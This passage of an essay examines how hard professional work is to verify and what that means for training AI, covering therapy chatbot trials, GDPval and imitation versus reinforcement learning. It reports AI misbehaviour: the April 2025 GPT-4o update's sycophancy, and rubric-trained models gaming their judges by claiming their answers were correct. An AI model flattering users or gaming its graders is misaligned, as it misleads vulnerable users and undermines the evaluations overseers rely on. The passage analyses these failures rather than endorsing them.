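The last option is adherence, meaning whether the therapist did what the treatment manual prescribes. This is easier to judge, but a therapist can follow every step with a client who needs something else. Chatbots seem prone to this fault. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which a chatbot showed a lot of empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual. Supervisors also cannot simply rely on therapists' own accounts of what they did. *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy* found that therapists who saw clients individually reported using more of the prescribed techniques than observers recorded.

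### How well therapists judge their own work

Therapists also overrate their own results. *Attitudes of psychotherapists towards their own performance* cites a 2012 survey by Walfish and colleagues in which American mental health professionals placed themselves, on average, at the 80th percentile of their peers. Accurate ratings would have averaged about the 50th.

In 2005, Hannan and colleagues tested whether therapists could predict which clients would get worse. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* summarises the study, in which therapists expected 3 of 550 clients to deteriorate and 40 did. Even if all three predictions were right, the therapists missed 37 of the 40 people who most needed a change of plan. This optimism is easy to overlook because a therapist who predicted that nobody would get worse would have been right 93% of the time.

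Experience doesn't seem to help much. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* cites a 2016 study by Goldberg and colleagues, who followed more than 150 therapists and 6,500 patients and found that the therapists became slightly less effective over time. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, a much smaller study of 29 therapists, those with more years of CBT experience scored somewhat lower on competence (a correlation of −0.33), though this could be due to chance.

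A likely reason is that therapists see at once whether a remark upset the client, but when a client stops coming, they seldom find out whether the client recovered or gave up. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* reports that 35 to 40% of patients in randomised trials do not improve, and that therapists are less likely than the patients themselves to recognise when treatment has failed.

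### Giving therapists the missing feedback

Some clinics now collect this information routinely. Clients fill in a short questionnaire at regular intervals, and the therapist sees how the score is changing. Many systems also compare the score with the expected course of treatment and warn the therapist if a client is "not on track".

*Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* summarises three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies:

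- In three studies, feedback to the therapist improved outcomes by an average of 0.39 standard deviations.
- In five studies, 12% of patients deteriorated with feedback and 20% without it, while 45% improved with feedback and 22% without it.
- In twelve studies, the average benefit was only 0.10 standard deviations, and it was no longer detectable at follow-up.

It is hard to confirm an effect as small as the last one. For a difference of $d$ standard deviations, at the same 5% significance and 80% power as before, each group needs

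$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.842)^2}{d^2}$$

patients. That is about 103 per group if $d$ is 0.39, but 1,570 if it is 0.10.

Feedback appears to help most with the clients whom therapists tend to misjudge. A systematic review, *Feedback from Outcome Measures and Treatment Effectiveness, Treatment Efficiency, and Collaborative Practice*, found a benefit in 73% of the studies that looked at clients who were not on track, though it counted a study as showing a benefit if even one outcome measure improved. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* reports that feedback also reduces dropout, but that the studies are often poor. In some of them, the measure of success was not independent of the questionnaires that guided the treatment, so therapists may partly have learned to improve the score.

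Even so, a few minutes of a client's time gives therapists information that they apparently don't get from years of practice. The benefit is probably real but modest.

### Trials of AI therapists

Researchers have used the same questionnaires to test chatbots. The best-known trial is of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by a team at Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe the trial in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. Through online advertisements, the team recruited 210 adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list.

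Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, so the result needs a comparison group. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that, for all three conditions studied, Therabot users improved more than people on a waiting list. But that comparison can't show whether the therapy helped or whether any friendly chatbot would have done as well.

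In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or neither. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with no chatbot. Their effects differed by 0.03 standard deviations, but with about 60 people per group, the researchers could reliably have detected only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

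*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports a larger trial in Israel. The trial assigned 995 distressed students to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy with human therapists, or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai's users improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy groups and 2.15 points more than the waiting list, so on this measure the human therapists did no better than the waiting list. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, Kai also had a human support team available around the clock.

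The fairest comparison with individual therapists comes from a Swedish trial of 263 adults with social anxiety, described in Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026). Most took a nine-week online CBT course, and four of the six groups received weekly written feedback on their homework from either an AI model or a therapist. The researchers told half of these participants the truth about who was writing and deceived the rest.

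Scores on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from around 40 to about 28 with AI feedback and about 26 with feedback from a therapist. Neither the actual author of the feedback nor the supposed one made a measurable difference. But if scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, for example, the trial would need about 565 people in each group to reliably detect a real two-point difference. Everyone took the same course, so the trial compared only the feedback, and a psychologist checked the AI's messages before they were sent.

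The AI scored level with the human therapists or slightly below them on the questionnaires, but some participants' replies to it suggested that it was exceptional. They wrote that nobody had ever understood them so well, and that their therapist had chosen the right profession.

Comparison groups make a large difference to the results. The company Slingshot AI tested its therapy chatbot on 299 adults with no comparison group, and *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis of controlled studies, found a benefit of 0.40 for depression and practically none for anxiety.

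### Clinicians grading chatbot replies

Trials take months, so developers also ask clinicians to grade individual replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the largest such effort. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. They found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

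The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, roughly as often as physicians agreed on HealthBench. How good this is depends on how many replies they approved. If they approved half, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved 80%, they would agree more often by chance, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair".

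OpenAI's automatic grader showed much larger gains than the clinicians' ratings did. On difficult mental health conversations, it rated 92% of the new model's replies as acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians used GPT-4o as the baseline. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its progress, which tends to inflate the result.

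### What happened when users' approval became a reward

Clinicians' opinions are expensive, but ChatGPT's users rate its replies for free. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it trained the GPT-4o update released on 24 and 25 April 2025.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The assessment doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

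An example with invented numbers shows how such a reward could do this. A user writes that the whole family is against them and that they want to cut off contact tonight. Reply A asks what happened and suggests waiting a few days. Reply B tells them to trust their instincts. The main reward gives A 0.8 and B 0.6, but 90% of users would give B a thumbs-up and only 50% would give one to A. If $w$ is the share of the total reward that comes from thumbs, the two replies score

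$$R_A=0.8(1-w)+0.5w,\qquad R_B=0.6(1-w)+0.9w$$

At $w=0.2$, A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.66. At $w=0.4$, A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.72, so training now makes B more likely even though the main reward is still higher for A.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. The update did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the fault obvious. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

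In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with replies that people regret the next day. It would help less when a client is happy for years with a therapist who never mentions the client's drinking. OpenAI later promised to block a release based on testers' impressions even when the numbers look good, which deals with the problem more directly.

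### Practising on simulated clients

Developers could avoid relying on approval by rewarding a model when its clients' symptoms improve, but RL needs too many clients. Huang and colleagues' training run used about 18,000 practice sessions, while the Israeli trial needed almost seven months, including follow-up, to get results from 995 people. A real client also can't start the same therapy over. Researchers therefore have a second language model play the client.

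In *TherapyGym*, each simulated client has a profile of beliefs, habits and problems. A small model, Qwen3-4B, plays the therapist in a short session, and a judge model scores the transcript:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{9}\frac{c_i}{6}-0.1\sum_{j=1}^{4}v_j$$

Here $c_i$ is the score from 0 to 6 on CBT skill $i$, and $v_j$ is 1 if the therapist commits safety failure $j$, such as not responding to a crisis. One more point on any skill adds 0.167 and ignoring a crisis subtracts only 0.1, so good marks elsewhere can offset a dangerous omission, as with the medical rubrics.

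The training worked better than this suggests. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were rating scored the model's skills at 0.15 out of 1 before training and 0.57 afterwards. The average rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20. When the researchers removed the penalty, the judge model found more failures than before. The trained model still mishandled crises at a rate of 0.2, down from 0.5.

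Huang and colleagues left two of the 11 skills, guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques, out of the reward because the experts agreed too little about them. The model improved on both anyway. But the reward covers only technique and safety, so a therapist could score well even if the client would not have got better.

*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) comes closer to rewarding the outcome. Its model gets up to 1 point when the simulated client's emotional state improves, and more for moving the counselling to its next stage, especially while the client feels good. The second reward encourages the model to do more than comfort the client. But a better mood during a conversation is much like a thumbs-up rating, and may not last.

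*The Thinking Therapist* (2025) considered RL with judge models but dropped it after repeated failures, partly for lack of a smooth enough reward. It relied instead on 50 synthetic therapy transcripts.

### Whether the simulated client is realistic

Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PatientAct* that existing simulated clients reveal private matters too readily, accept a therapist's new interpretation without resistance, and resolve their main problem in one session. A model that practises on them may never learn what to do when a client changes the subject. *PatientAct*'s simulated clients hold back sensitive material and resist by saying less, avoiding the topic or changing their manner.

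The most thorough check, led by Google DeepMind, is *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026). It studied the first interview with a patient, in which a psychiatrist works out what is wrong. The team used RL to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on about 48,000 simulated cases, with patients who disclosed important facts only if the model earned their trust or asked the right questions. Then 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, each run with both the trained and the untrained model, and 15 other psychiatrists graded the transcripts. Neither group knew which model was which.

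The graders gave the trained model the higher score in 46 of the 60 scenarios. They rated its list of possible diagnoses as appropriate 68% of the time, compared with 33% for the untrained model. So practice on simulated patients carried over to people. The trained model was clearly better on 17 of the 18 clinical skills the graders scored. The exception was fostering the relationship, although the psychiatrists playing the patients reported better rapport.

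The simulated patients were much less useful for measuring the improvement. The improvement was 2.11 standard deviations with simulated patients and an automatic grader, but 0.71 when psychiatrists played the patients and did the grading. The simulation also barely indicated which scenarios had improved most (a correlation of 0.09). The trained model typically spoke 16 times in an interview with a simulated patient and 60 times with a psychiatrist playing one. That fits the complaint that simulated clients give in too easily, though the two settings also used different software.

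The psychiatrists who played patients may also have been too easy. Schmidgall and colleagues note that they might act out symptoms more neatly than real patients would. In a separate test with 256 simulated patients designed to be difficult, the trained model failed to send people for urgent help in 12.9% of cases, down from 30.5%. It failed most often when the patient hid a crisis behind an ordinary physical complaint. A safety filter that removes dangerous sentences from replies can't help when the model never asks the question that would have revealed the danger.

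## The professions compared

The table sets the six professions against the five tests of verifiability, mostly with figures from the studies already described.

| Profession | Agreement | Delay | Luck | Cost of a check | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Tests give everyone the same result, but maintainers accepted only 68% of human changes already merged | Seconds for a test, years for ease of upkeep | Almost none in a test | Almost nothing once someone has written the tests | Thousands of attempts from the same code |
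| Medicine | Kappa about 0.36 for physicians grading chatbot answers | Up to two years for a cancer that screening missed | High: over 99% of screened women had no known cancer, so a careless reading usually does no visible harm | About 139,000 patients to test one AI tool | A doctor can reread a scan but not redo a treatment |
| Law | Kappa 0.59 for experts marking answers in law and finance | Weeks for a benefits hearing; some contract clauses never face a test | High: plaintiffs' win rate in federal courts fell from almost 70% to just over 30% in ten years | A minute to look up a citation, but much of the research again to find an omission | Nobody can retry a case before the same judge |
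| Scientific research | Kappa about 0.35 for two conference committees | Short for a computer-checked proof, seven years or more for a paper's influence | 97% of psychology experiments had significant results, but only 36% of repeats did | For an experiment, about as much as the original | Yes for proofs and many experiments, no for the choice of a problem |
| Management | Accountants mostly agree on a company's profit | About three years for a new CEO to make a difference | One year's luck (5.7 points of return on assets) exceeds the spread between CEOs (3.7) | About $3.4 million to compare AI-run cafés with human-run ones | Only in simulations |
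| Counselling | About 0.52 beyond chance for two practitioners scoring chatbot sessions | Weeks or months for a symptom questionnaire | Depression scores changed by 2.62 points with a chatbot and 2.59 without | 1,570 clients per group to confirm a small benefit | Only with simulated clients |

The professions differ most in how soon results appear and whether a case can be repeated. A programmer sees the result of a test within seconds, while a board waits about three years to see what a new chief executive has achieved. People can restart the same case from the same point only in software and parts of science. The other professions mostly have to use substitutes such as old scans, simulated clients and toy businesses.

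The professions differ much less than one might expect in how well evaluators agree about the work. Committees judging scientific papers showed about as much agreement as physicians grading chatbot answers, and less than practitioners scoring therapy sessions. The comparison is loose because it is easier to agree on a single criterion than on a whole paper.

A good result on one test doesn't make up for a bad result on another. Managers, for example, have perhaps the most widely accepted measure of success of the six professions, but their work is still among the hardest to judge.

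Agreement can vary more within a profession than between professions. The kappas in the table range from 0.35 to 0.59. Within counselling, agreement ranged from 0.23 for guided discovery to 0.72 for pacing, a range twice as wide, although those figures come from few sessions. Pathologists are far more consistent about invasive cancers than about borderline cells. How well AI seems to do "medicine" or "law" therefore depends heavily on which tasks it is tested on.

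### One method for 44 occupations

The studies behind the table used different methods, so it would be better to test many occupations in the same way. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tried this with 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the American economy. From each sector it took the five mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total pay, except for one sector that supplied only four. The 44 include software developers, lawyers, registered nurses, pharmacists and several kinds of manager, but no physicians, therapists or research scientists.

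Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a legal brief. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. In one example from Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, a police firearms coordinator has to write a report for the chief about buying new rifles.

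For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. This agreement is modest. Leaving ties aside, if experts preferred the professional's work 65% of the time, for example, they would agree 54.5% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.36, about the same as for physicians on HealthBench.

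An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. It agreed with them less on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. The grader could not reliably mark 12 of the 220 tasks. Three of these were software tasks, which it failed to mark because it could run only Python.

Experts' preferences also show little about how bad the losing work was, because a slightly thin report and a dangerous diagnosis each count as one loss. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, those experts preferred the model's work in 23% of the new ratings. They called it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including roughly 3% where they called it catastrophic. In the remaining half or so, they found it acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

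### What a slow check costs

GDPval also reports how long it takes to check professional work, which is rarely measured. The tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, and graders needed 109 minutes to assess the results, or 27% as long. Graders had to read at least two pieces of work, so a supervisor with only one to read might be quicker.

GPT-5 finished its work in roughly four and a half minutes, about 90 times faster than a professional. But Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that a professional who lets GPT-5 try once, checks the result and redoes it if it isn't good enough would finish only 1.12 times faster than one working alone. With the weaker GPT-4o, the professional would be slower than without AI.

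The professional could also keep asking for new attempts until one is good enough. The expected time is then

$$T=\frac{M+R}{w}$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the time for one check, and $w$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, which for GPT-5 was 39%. This gives (4.5 + 109)/0.39, or about 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times faster than working alone. If a check took one minute, as it might with a good test suite, the same model would need only 14 minutes and be about 29 times faster.

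These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that this is too pessimistic, because people improve their instructions after a failure and get faster at checking. The calculation also leaves out the damage from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. Even so, two occupations in which AI does equally good work could benefit very differently, because the results are much quicker to check in one than in the other.

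### Does AI do better where work is easier to check?

According to verifier's law, AI should be better at work that is easier to check. Some of GDPval's results fit this prediction. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals. Transformer reported that experts usually preferred the software that Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 wrote to the software that professionals wrote. Models did less well in many occupations that depend on building relationships, working out what a client wants, or making judgement calls.

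But Claude also did well on editors' work, and no test suite can measure whether an edited article reads well. Transformer suggests a different explanation, that models succeed when all the relevant facts fit into the request. Such tasks are often easy to check too, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

The format of the work also affects the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge work* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on slide presentations but 14% on plain text. Occupations that mostly produce plain text could therefore look hard for AI for reasons unrelated to verifiability. The two formats also tend to come from different occupations, so occupation may explain part of the gap.

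The models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks newer models by comparing their work on OpenAI's tasks with each other's. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1,866, but Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1,857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,856) are well within the margin of error. Opus 5.5 would win about 69% of comparisons with Claude Opus 5, which came out two months earlier, according to the usual formula for such ratings. Each model gets one rating for all 44 occupations, so the ranking can't show whether the models improved more at software than at law.

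The results of a larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, mostly don't fit the prediction. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to keep only those on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. More than 40 models attempted specific examples of these tasks, and people with experience of the job rated each answer from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer as at least minimally sufficient without edits.

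The survey covers more than 10,000 tasks. Its first results, from over 17,000 ratings of more than 3,000 tasks, include these success rates for the groups closest to the six professions:

| Occupational group | Success rate | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners | 65.9% | 1,395 |
| Community and social service, including counsellors | 62.2% | 720 |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.9% | 1,955 |
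| Management | 52.7% | 1,920 |
| Natural and social sciences | 51.8% | 595 |
| Law | 46.8% | 250 |

Computing work is the easiest to verify, yet it scores ten points below healthcare and six below the group that includes counsellors, so verifiability does not decide the order. Law comes last, which might fit the prediction that work scores lower when it is harder to verify, but it has only 250 ratings, so the margin of error is at least 6 points either way.

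These averages cover many models, including small and old ones, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The overall level is therefore out of date, and the order of the professions may be too, especially if developers have since put more effort into some than others.

### Why the test is weak

The order in the table could be misleading even if every rater was honest and experienced, because faults are harder to see in some professions' work. A programmer can often see that a piece of code will fail, but a counsellor can't tell from a treatment plan whether the client would get better. When raters miss faults, they accept bad work and the success rate goes up.

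Suppose half of a model's code is good, and raters notice 90% of the faulty code and accept everything else. They will accept 55% of the code, which is the 50% that is good plus 5% that is faulty. Now suppose only 30% of the model's counselling plans are good, and raters notice half of the bad ones. They will accept 65% of the plans, which is the 30% that are good plus 35% that are bad. The model would appear better at counselling than at coding, although it was much worse. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because measuring them would require the reliable check that counselling lacks.

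The opposite error is also possible. Lawyers may reject sound advice because they dislike a model's style, so law's low score doesn't prove that the work was bad.

Ratings also depend on the standard that raters apply. According to the curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their data, models' answers to a task that takes a person an hour are minimally sufficient about 63% of the time, reach average quality about 52% of the time, and reach superior quality about 28% of the time. If managers in one field have a stricter idea of "minimally sufficient" than those in another, that alone could produce a ten-point gap between the fields.

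The study also removed much of what makes software easy to check. Each request had to contain everything needed, so the study couldn't include tasks that depend on opening files or working in a software environment.

Scoring answers against rubrics doesn't make results comparable across professions. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2026), experts with doctorates in physics or chemistry, or MBAs in finance or consulting, judged more than 7,000 pairs of an answer and a criterion. The best model, GPT-5, scored 65.9% overall. As with the legal and financial criteria in *PRBench*, a high score in one field may only mean that its experts wrote easier criteria. Using *ProfBench*'s judge models cuts the cost of marking by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which makes large comparisons affordable but doesn't make the criteria in different fields equally hard.

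Finally, six professions are too few to test whether verifiability tracks success rates. Ranking them from most to least verifiable as software, medicine, science, law, counselling and management gives a rank correlation of 0.26 with the success rates, where 1 would mean the same order. With six items, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Another reader of the first table might also reasonably choose a different order. A better test would score individual tasks for verifiability and compare thousands of them within each profession.

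### What self-contained tasks leave out

To compare AI with professionals fairly, researchers have to give both the same information and ask for a product that someone can grade. These requirements exclude much of the work that is hardest to check. GDPval, which Epoch AI describes as a test of "well-specified tasks", leaves out work that requires extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that people find hard to put into words), communication between people, or confidential personal details.

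These exclusions affect some professions more than others. Fixing a bug from a clear report is close to a programmer's real job. A manager can write a plan for a merger in a day, but it may take years to learn whether the merger was a good idea. A counselling benchmark could include the notes from a session but not the session itself, so a model could match counsellors on every task without anyone learning whether it can help a client.

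Patwardhan and colleagues measured a small part of what is missing by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. In many jobs, deciding what the problem is takes more skill than solving it, and clients ask for help because they don't know the right answer. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may cope better.

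The task lists researchers choose from also have gaps. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations. The workers mentioned 79 tasks that had no counterpart in the O\*NET database. GDPval and the study by Mertens and colleagues both rely on it, so they probably share its omissions.

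### Scoring occupations for tacit knowledge

Researchers could try to measure hard-to-check work directly, by scoring every task for how much tacit knowledge it requires. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, did this for about 19,000 O\*NET tasks. Three AI models (o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) read a short description of each task and scored it from 0 to 2 on four factors:

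- how much people differ in their ability to do it
- how much tacit knowledge it requires
- how much data exists for training AI on it
- how far the human brain still has an advantage over neural networks

Schaal averaged the four factors, giving double weight to tasks that are central to an occupation. Management, technical fields and the sciences ranked as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the hardest. Management ranks high even though it does badly on four of the five tests of verifiability. The index gives tacit knowledge only a quarter of the weight and doesn't measure whether anyone can check the result.

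The scores are also uncertain. Scores from o4-mini had a correlation of 0.81 with Claude's but only 0.60 with Gemini's, and Gemini successfully scored only about 60% of the tasks. Models that learned from similar text may also share mistaken ideas about a job. Schaal didn't have people check the scores directly, and relies on a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier index that had used human raters. The paper contradicts itself on whether tacit knowledge goes with higher or lower pay, possibly because a high score means a task needs little tacit knowledge, which would reverse the sign of the relationship.

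Other indices of how AI affects work don't measure the effort needed to check that work. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies, 16 of which used O\*NET. They sort the studies by whether they measure automation, help for human workers, or exposure to AI in general, and none of these categories covers checking.

GDPval's review times come closest to showing how long work takes to check compared with how long it takes to do. OpenAI recorded them for individual tasks, so it could calculate this ratio for each occupation. But a low ratio wouldn't always mean that the work is easy to check. A partner may approve a junior lawyer's settlement advice in ten minutes because it is plainly right, or because another hour of reading wouldn't reveal whether it was wrong.

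## How much of this work AI learns by imitation

If hardly anyone can check professional work quickly, AI presumably has to learn it by copying people, much as Karpathy suggested. But "copying" can mean three different things. Take a model that is learning to advise clients on whether to settle a lawsuit:

- Copying text: the model learns to predict whatever lawyers, clients and journalists have written about settlements, good or bad. This happens in pretraining.
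- Copying chosen answers: the model learns to reproduce a few thousand letters of advice that senior lawyers picked out as good. This is supervised fine-tuning.
- Copying judgements: a second model learns which letters senior lawyers prefer. The first model then writes letters of its own, and the second model scores them.

Training a model with a reward that imitates judgements is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), because the model learns from its own attempts. Only the reward is learned by imitation, so the model may end up writing letters unlike any it has read.

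A model trained to imitate text learns to give common advice, which may be poor. It also learns only from what people wrote down, and a letter of advice seldom records the phone calls that informed it.

A model needs enough good examples to learn by copying chosen answers, and it may pick up their style more easily than their substance. In an experiment in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model first copied answers that a teacher model had written to satisfy a rubric, then went through RL with rubric scores as the reward. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75% of its answers for phrases such as claims that the answer was correct or met the requirements. When the researchers told the judge model to give no credit for such claims alone, the overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The same change barely affected the score of another model, which had first practised on its own attempts with a teacher's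 guidance.

A model can improve further by copying people's judgements, because people can often recognise a better letter than they could write. But it can't learn to prefer sound advice that the senior lawyers would mark down. It also learns to exploit whatever the judge it copies overrates, as the medical models did with their rubrics. This may not show in the training score. In one run in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the score stayed at 0.50 while the share of correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

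### When a copy beats its teachers

A model that copies many people can outperform all of them, even without a reward. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this happens. Suppose $k$ experts each wrote an equal share of the training answers, and expert $i$ scores $R_i$ on average. A model that copies them perfectly gives every answer exactly as often as they do, so its expected score is their average:

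$$R_{\text{copy}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i\ \le\ \max_i R_i$$

A perfect copy therefore never beats the best expert. But developers can adjust a setting called temperature, which changes how the model chooses among possible answers. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer, which is in effect the majority vote of the experts.

Suppose five doctors each get a yes-or-no diagnosis right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right with probability

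$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.7^{\,j}\,0.3^{\,5-j}\approx 0.84$$

A model that copied the five doctors perfectly would be right 70% of the time. At a low temperature, the same model would be right 84% of the time, because it would give the majority's answer. With 101 such doctors, the majority would almost never be wrong.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work: each person must do better than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. Suppose a fifth of cases mislead all five doctors in the same way, and each doctor is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of five is right only 79% of the time. Adding more doctors who are misled by the same cases could never raise this above 80%.

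Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, training small models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. At a very low temperature, both models played at about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different places. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players. The researchers link this to less variety in its data, since a vote helps less when players make the same mistakes.

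A model can learn to answer well from experts who are individually poor, if their errors are scattered widely enough. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained to imitate their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was the most common.

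Abreu and colleagues also describe two routes that don't require errors to be independent. If people write mostly about what they know, the training data contains more tax advice from tax lawyers than from anyone else, and the model learns mainly from them. This worked in their simulation even when each expert knew at most a tenth of the facts. A model may also combine facts that no single person had put together. If one author writes that a certain enzyme breaks down a drug, and another writes that grapefruit juice blocks this enzyme, a model trained on both texts may infer that grapefruit juice makes the drug stronger.

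Disagreement among experts makes work harder to judge, but it seems less harmful when a model learns by copying them, because some of it is random error that the model can average out. Mistakes that experts share are worse for such a model, and high agreement can conceal them.

There is no good measure of how many mistakes professionals share, but language models share many. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but it was often outvoted. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) also found that the best single model did better than mixed groups. Human lawyers probably make more varied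 mistakes than models that learned from similar text, but a developer still can't assume that collecting more opinions will correct those mistakes.

### Imitation and RL on the same model

Imitation and RL are hard to compare in finished products because developers use both and change many other things at once. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had been pretrained but not yet trained to be an assistant.

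Each run used 5,000 examples or questions. For competition problems in mathematics, a program checked the final answer. For open-ended chat requests, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole reply without a reference answer. The researchers also tried the reward model on the mathematics problems alone and on an equal mix of mathematics problems and chat requests.

They measured chat quality with two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In Arena-Hard, a judge model compares replies to difficult requests with those of an early version of GPT-4. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won:

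| Training | Arena-Hard | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 26.5 | 71.6 | 58.5 |
| Copying example chats | 12.6 | 46.2 | 64.6 |
| Copying mathematics solutions | 25.5 | 65.8 | 62.2 |
| RL on mathematics, answer check | 64.2 | 79.8 | 82.9 |
| RL on mathematics, reward model | 65.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 |
| RL on mathematics and chat, reward model | 76.6 | 78.6 | 81.1 |
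| RL on chat, reward model | 79.4 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

Training the model to copy example chats cut its Arena-Hard score by more than half. This is weak evidence against imitation in general, because the examples came from a single 2023 collection and the model went through them three times, while the RL runs went through their questions 15 times. Training the model to copy mathematics solutions also seems to have gone wrong. It then scored 10.1% on a multiple-choice science test, where guessing would have scored about 25%, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Yet it did slightly better than any of the RL runs on the hardest competition problems.

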